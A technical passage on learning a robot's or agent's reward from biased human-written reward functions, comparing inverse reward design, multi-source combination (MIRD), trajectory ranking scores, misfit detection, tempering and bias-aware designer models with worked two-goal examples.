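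Fourteen robotics experts from the researchers' own institution then designed rewards over four rounds. Because there was no true reward to compare with, He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, which covered faults such as collisions, driving off the road and stopping. Rewards from the assisted process caused the fewest violations on average. The system also found faults that the rules missed, such as scenes where the car narrowly avoided a collision. These broke no rule, but the experts rated them as bad driving.

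This safeguard can reduce systematic error by giving the designer a reason to correct herself. P23 might never have tested the reward with food and water in opposite corners, but a system that proposed this layout could have shown the agent standing at the water. The designer would also see planned behaviour rather than that of a half-trained agent. The benefit depends on her recognising the failure. Failures from myopic reward writing are easy to recognise, but a designer who doesn't notice vases may watch the robot break another one and approve.

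The system also has to be able to find the relevant environment. He and Dragan note that the method works best when the development environments include everything the robot will meet after deployment. If none of them contains lava, the system can't propose a test with lava. He and Dragan also simplify the calculation for choosing an environment with the generous assumption that the designer will respond to each proposed environment with exactly her true reward.

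Their inference keeps the original designer model and treats each new proxy as independent of the earlier ones. This can cause trouble when a designer discovers an oversight. The method lets her add a feature at any time, and the system then re-evaluates all her earlier proxies with that feature included. Suppose she overlooks the vase in the first room and writes the short-path proxy. In the second room she notices a vase, adds a feature for vases and writes the long-path proxy. The second proxy is 8 to 1 evidence that vases matter, but the system now also counts the first as 18.6 to 1 evidence that they don't. Overall, it still favours "vases don't matter" by 2.3 to 1, even though she has just corrected the mistake.

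The normalising constant causes this error by comparing her first proxy with rewards that use a feature she didn't yet have. The system could instead compare each proxy only with rewards she could have written at the time. If none of those would have sent the robot the long way round, the first proxy would provide no evidence about vases.

### A second source of evidence

Evidence from another source may not share the bias of the written reward. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. A system that learns from her words will infer that she prefers toast, while one that learns from her choices will infer that she prefers cake, so at least one of them is wrong about her.

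The usual way to combine the two is to multiply their likelihoods. If both models are confident but conflict, every candidate reward fits one source very badly, and the result depends on small differences between poor fits. In the two-goal example, suppose the designer writes D but, when given the controls, feeds the agent as F would. If the system scores both acts by the same formula and starts from even odds, it favours B by 2.3 to 1, because D is the stronger evidence.

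Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose a method called Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), which keeps a range of possible compromises between two input rewards. To generate one candidate reward, the system

- draws a random number b between 0 and 1;
- simulates a set of behaviours in which each comes from the first input reward with probability b and otherwise from the second;
- uses inverse reinforcement learning to find the reward that best explains the mixture.

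Repeating these steps gives a distribution over rewards. The paper proves that every reward in the distribution leads to average behaviour between those of the two inputs, so none earns less true reward than the worse input. This is a weak guarantee if one input is very bad. With F and D as the inputs, the worst case under goal A is still a score of 0.

A variant called MIRD-IF can take each feature's weight from either input reward, so it also covers cases where the first source is wrong about one feature and the second is wrong about another. The researchers compared the methods in a simulated kitchen where flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. One input reward strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. Under MIRD, only cake or toast remains likely, so making dough is safe. Under MIRD-IF, both strong preferences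 might be errors and Alice might want pasta, so the agent should keep the flour.

The agent in these tests tried to preserve its options. It subtracted a penalty from the value of any action that reduced its ability to earn the possible rewards later:

penalty = average over possible rewards of max(value of waiting − value of acting, 0)

An agent like this can start on a plan and stop before an irreversible step. But the average weights each reward by its probability, so the agent does little to protect a goal that the system has almost ruled out.

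Combining sources of evidence reduces random error, and also systematic error if the sources err in different ways. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their approach has trouble when both inputs agree on bad behaviour. This could easily happen with two kinds of evidence from one person. A designer who doesn't notice the vase will leave it out of her written reward and break it in her demonstrations, and people who reward an agent by hand can be as myopic as people who write reward functions. Evidence from someone else, or from the same person in a setting where the bias has less effect, is more likely to help.

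*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that two sources of evidence about a reward together leave fewer possible rewards than either does alone if each rules out something the other leaves open. The paper adds that most sources seem to leave similar things open in a fixed environment, and suggests using data from several environments. The result is about ambiguity, so it doesn't show that a second source will correct a misleading first one.

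### Rankings of whole trajectories

A designer who misjudges the numbers in a reward function may still be able to tell which of two episodes went better. The practitioners in the study by Muslimani and colleagues chose the better of two rewards far more often when they could see how well each agreed with an expert's ranking of sample episodes. The score, called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, compares the expert's ranking with the ranking by total reward:

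score = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of episode pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the expert's ranking. The score is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

This can expose a myopic reward. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water and the designer ranks three 28-step episodes that start at the water. In the first, the agent walks to the food, eats and walks back. In the second, it drinks the whole time. In the third, it wanders off, becomes thirsty and never eats or drinks. She ranks the first highest and the other two equal, because the agent never eats in either. P25's reward gives the eating trip about 2.35, drinking 8.4 and wandering a negative total. That ranks one pair as she does and reverses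 another, so the reward scores 0. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1], which counts time without hunger, scores 1.

The check works because the designer judges complete episodes and the computer does the adding up that she neglected. But the sample must include the episode that exposes the fault. Without the drinking episode, P25's reward would rank the only remaining pair as she does and also score 1. Muslimani and colleagues recommend a varied sample and took theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, scores based on 12 episodes correlated closely with scores based on 1,200.

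The ranking in their study was free of human bias because the researchers generated it from the actual task score and presented it as an expert's. They warn that a ranking that doesn't reflect what people want could mislead the design process. A designer who overlooks vases would rank the short path above the long one, and a reward that ignores vases would score a perfect 1. The method is therefore promising against myopic reward writing but does little against feature-blind reward writing. The practitioners also chose only between existing rewards, so the study doesn't show how much the score would help someone write a new one.

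### Detecting a poor fit

A system could also look for signs that its model of the designer is wrong. The robot built by Bobu and colleagues did this by lowering its estimate of β when no candidate reward explained a person's behaviour well.

This check finds nothing when a designer in the two-goal example always writes D. Under goal B, the probability of a single D is 88% and of three in a row is 68%, so the designs look normal once the system favours B. Even before it sees any designs, with odds of 9 to 1 for A, the system gives three Ds a probability of 6.8%, mostly because there is a 10% chance that she wants B. That is above the usual 5% cutoff, so a statistical test would not reject the model.

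The check works better for a less consistent designer. Suppose she writes six Ds in ten designs. Someone who wanted B would write six or fewer Ds only about 2.3% of the time, and someone who wanted A would write six or more only about twice in a million. Both explanations look doubtful, so the system has a reason to stop and ask. The warning disappears if the system also considers blends of A and B, because one blend fits her designs exactly.

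Misfit detection is most useful when a bias produces behaviour that no candidate goal would produce. It can't detect a bias that produces exactly the behaviour another candidate goal would. It doesn't correct random or systematic errors by itself, but it can stop the robot from acting on those it detects.

### Tempering the evidence

If the system can't tell whether its designer model is wrong, it can put less trust in everything the model implies. Tempering does this by raising the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1 before applying Bayes' rule:

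P(goal | designs) ∝ P(designs | goal)^η × P(goal)

With η = 0.2, a D in the two-goal example multiplies the odds for B by 1.8 instead of 18.6, and an F multiplies the odds for A by 1.5 instead of 8. If A starts ahead by 9 to 1, it is still ahead by about 1.6 to 1 after three Ds, but a fourth D puts B ahead. The threshold stays at exactly 41.6% because tempering weakens the evidence for both goals in the same proportion, so tempering only delays the wrong conclusion. In the second approximation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, β is already an exponent on the likelihood, so lowering it has the same effect.

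A stronger version sets η to 1/n, where n is the number of designs, so that all the designs together count as much as one average design. The evidence from a run of Ds then never exceeds 18.6 to 1, however long the run. This is the right amount if the designer wrote one reward with the assumed error rate and copied it into every environment.

This version wastes much useful evidence if the designs are independent. When a designer wants A and writes D in two of ten designs, the designs would normally provide evidence of about 48,000 to 1 for A. With η = 1/10, the evidence is only 2.9 to 1, and further designs with the same share of Ds would never increase it. Horter and colleagues avoid this loss by lowering β only for comparisons that look biased, but the system then needs a way to recognize the bias.

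### Allowing for a persistent habit

If the likely bias is known, the system can include it in its designer model. For example, the model could assign a 20% chance that the designer writes D regardless of what she wants, and an 80% chance that she chooses as the original model assumes. The model also has to specify whether the bias is a fixed trait of the designer or occurs separately in each design.

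If each design has its own 20% chance of bias, the likelihood is a product:

P(designs | goal) = product over designs of [0.8 × P(design | goal, no bias) + 0.2 × P(design | bias)]

If a designer either has the bias in all her designs or in none, the likelihood is a sum of two products:

P(designs | goal) = 0.8 × [product of P(design | goal, no bias)] + 0.2 × [product of P(design | bias)]

The table compares the resulting odds for the wrong goal, B, starting from even odds.

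| Designs so far | Original model | Bias redrawn for each design | Bias persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 18.6 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| D, D | 345 | 14.5 | 4.1 |
| D, D, D | 6,400 | 55 | 3.7 |

For a single design, the probability of D is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.047 = 0.238 under A and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.881 = 0.905 under B, so one D favors B by 3.8 to 1. If the system redraws the bias each time, the odds multiply by this factor with each D. If the bias persists, the odds can never exceed 5 to 1 however many Ds she writes, because the habit alone gives any run of Ds a probability of at least 0.2 under A, and no probability under B can exceed 1.

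The odds in the last column even fall as the run gets longer, to about 2.1 to 1 after ten Ds. A designer who wanted B would still write an occasional F, so a long unbroken run of Ds is more likely to come from a habit.

Starting from the original odds of 9 to 1 for A, a system that allows for a persistent habit still puts the odds at 2.4 to 1 for A after three Ds, whereas the original model would put them at 712 to 1 for B. With the odds at 2.4 to 1 for A, a planner that maximises expected reward sends the agent to eat, so it doesn't need a cautious planning rule to avoid the mistake.

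The repair is fragile if the system assumes that the habit has no exceptions, so a model of a habit should allow for lapses. Suppose the biased designer writes three Ds and then an F, her one good design. The F rules out a habit of always writing D, so the system returns to the original model. The odds for B then jump from 3.7:1 to about 800:1, which makes the inference much worse. If the system instead assumes that a biased designer writes D 90% of the time, the same four designs favour B by only 5.4:1.

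The repair also requires specifying the bias beforehand, and allowing for D doesn't help with a designer who has some other habit. Someone has to choose the 20% too. Even in the easiest Hungry Thirsty layout, 17% of experts wrote rewards that failed. That figure gives a rough idea of the scale, but it doesn't measure how many people have a firm habit.

If the designer does want the agent free of thirst, three Ds should count strongly in favour of B, but the system treats them as weak evidence in this case too. An unbroken run of Ds, however long, never favours B by more than about 4.1 to 1, which isn't enough to overcome initial odds of 9 to 1 for A. The designer would need to provide other evidence, perhaps by answering a question about the agent's behaviour or by writing a reward for a goal that the system has already been given.

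Redrawing the bias for each design makes more sense when each design comes from a different person. Doing so raises the threshold from 41.6% to about 61%, because a D becomes weaker evidence for B while an F is as strong as before. The 53% failure rate in the hardest Hungry Thirsty layout lies between the two thresholds, so if every failure counted as a D, this model would converge on A, whereas the original converged on B. A group of designers therefore gives the system a better chance of converging on A than one designer who writes many rewards, unless most of the group share the bias.

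### What cautious planning still needs

Worst-case planning protects the designer only if the sampled rewards include her true reward or one that ranks the available plans similarly. Krasheninnikov and colleagues make a similar point about using inferred rewards in new environments. In a familiar kitchen, the distribution only needs to contain a reward that leads to the right behaviour there. In a new kitchen, rewards that previously led to the same behaviour may lead to different behaviour, so the distribution should contain the true one. For example, a reward that ignores vases can work in a kitchen without vases but fail in one that has them.

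Drawing more samples helps in principle. With the original model and initial odds of 9 to 1, a planner needs eight samples after one D for a 95% chance of including goal A at least once, and about 2,100 after three Ds. If the system allows for a persistent habit in the designer, three samples are enough after the same three Ds, so caution works well with a better designer model.

The system could also plan for the worst case among all rewards whose posterior probability is above some cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.1%, A would still be included after three Ds, when its probability is 0.14%, but not after a fourth. A lower cutoff keeps A for longer, but it also lets more rewards that nobody wants rule out plans. No cutoff helps if the system can't represent the true reward.

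When the true reward may be missing, the agent can limit how hard it optimises. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study agents that pursue a fixed and imperfect proxy reward. Under certain conditions, including that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, they prove that a highly capable agent behaves safely only if its proxy contains a very large amount of information about the true reward. They also consider an agent that balances its proxy reward against staying close to a harmless starting policy:

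maximise λ × (expected proxy reward) − (divergence from the starting policy)

A higher λ means stronger optimisation. Their Theorem 3 shows that, under a mild condition and with a small enough λ, even a proxy with very little information about the true reward can lead to better results than any policy chosen without such information.

The theorem guarantees that some such proxy exists, but a biased designer may not have written it. Suppose the system has wrongly settled on goal B, and the starting policy chooses between F and D at random. The starting policy scores 0.30 under the designer's real goal. The score falls to 0.24 at λ = 1 and to 0.07 at λ = 5. Weak optimisation keeps most of the starting policy's value, but any optimisation makes the result worse because goal B ranks F and D in the wrong order.
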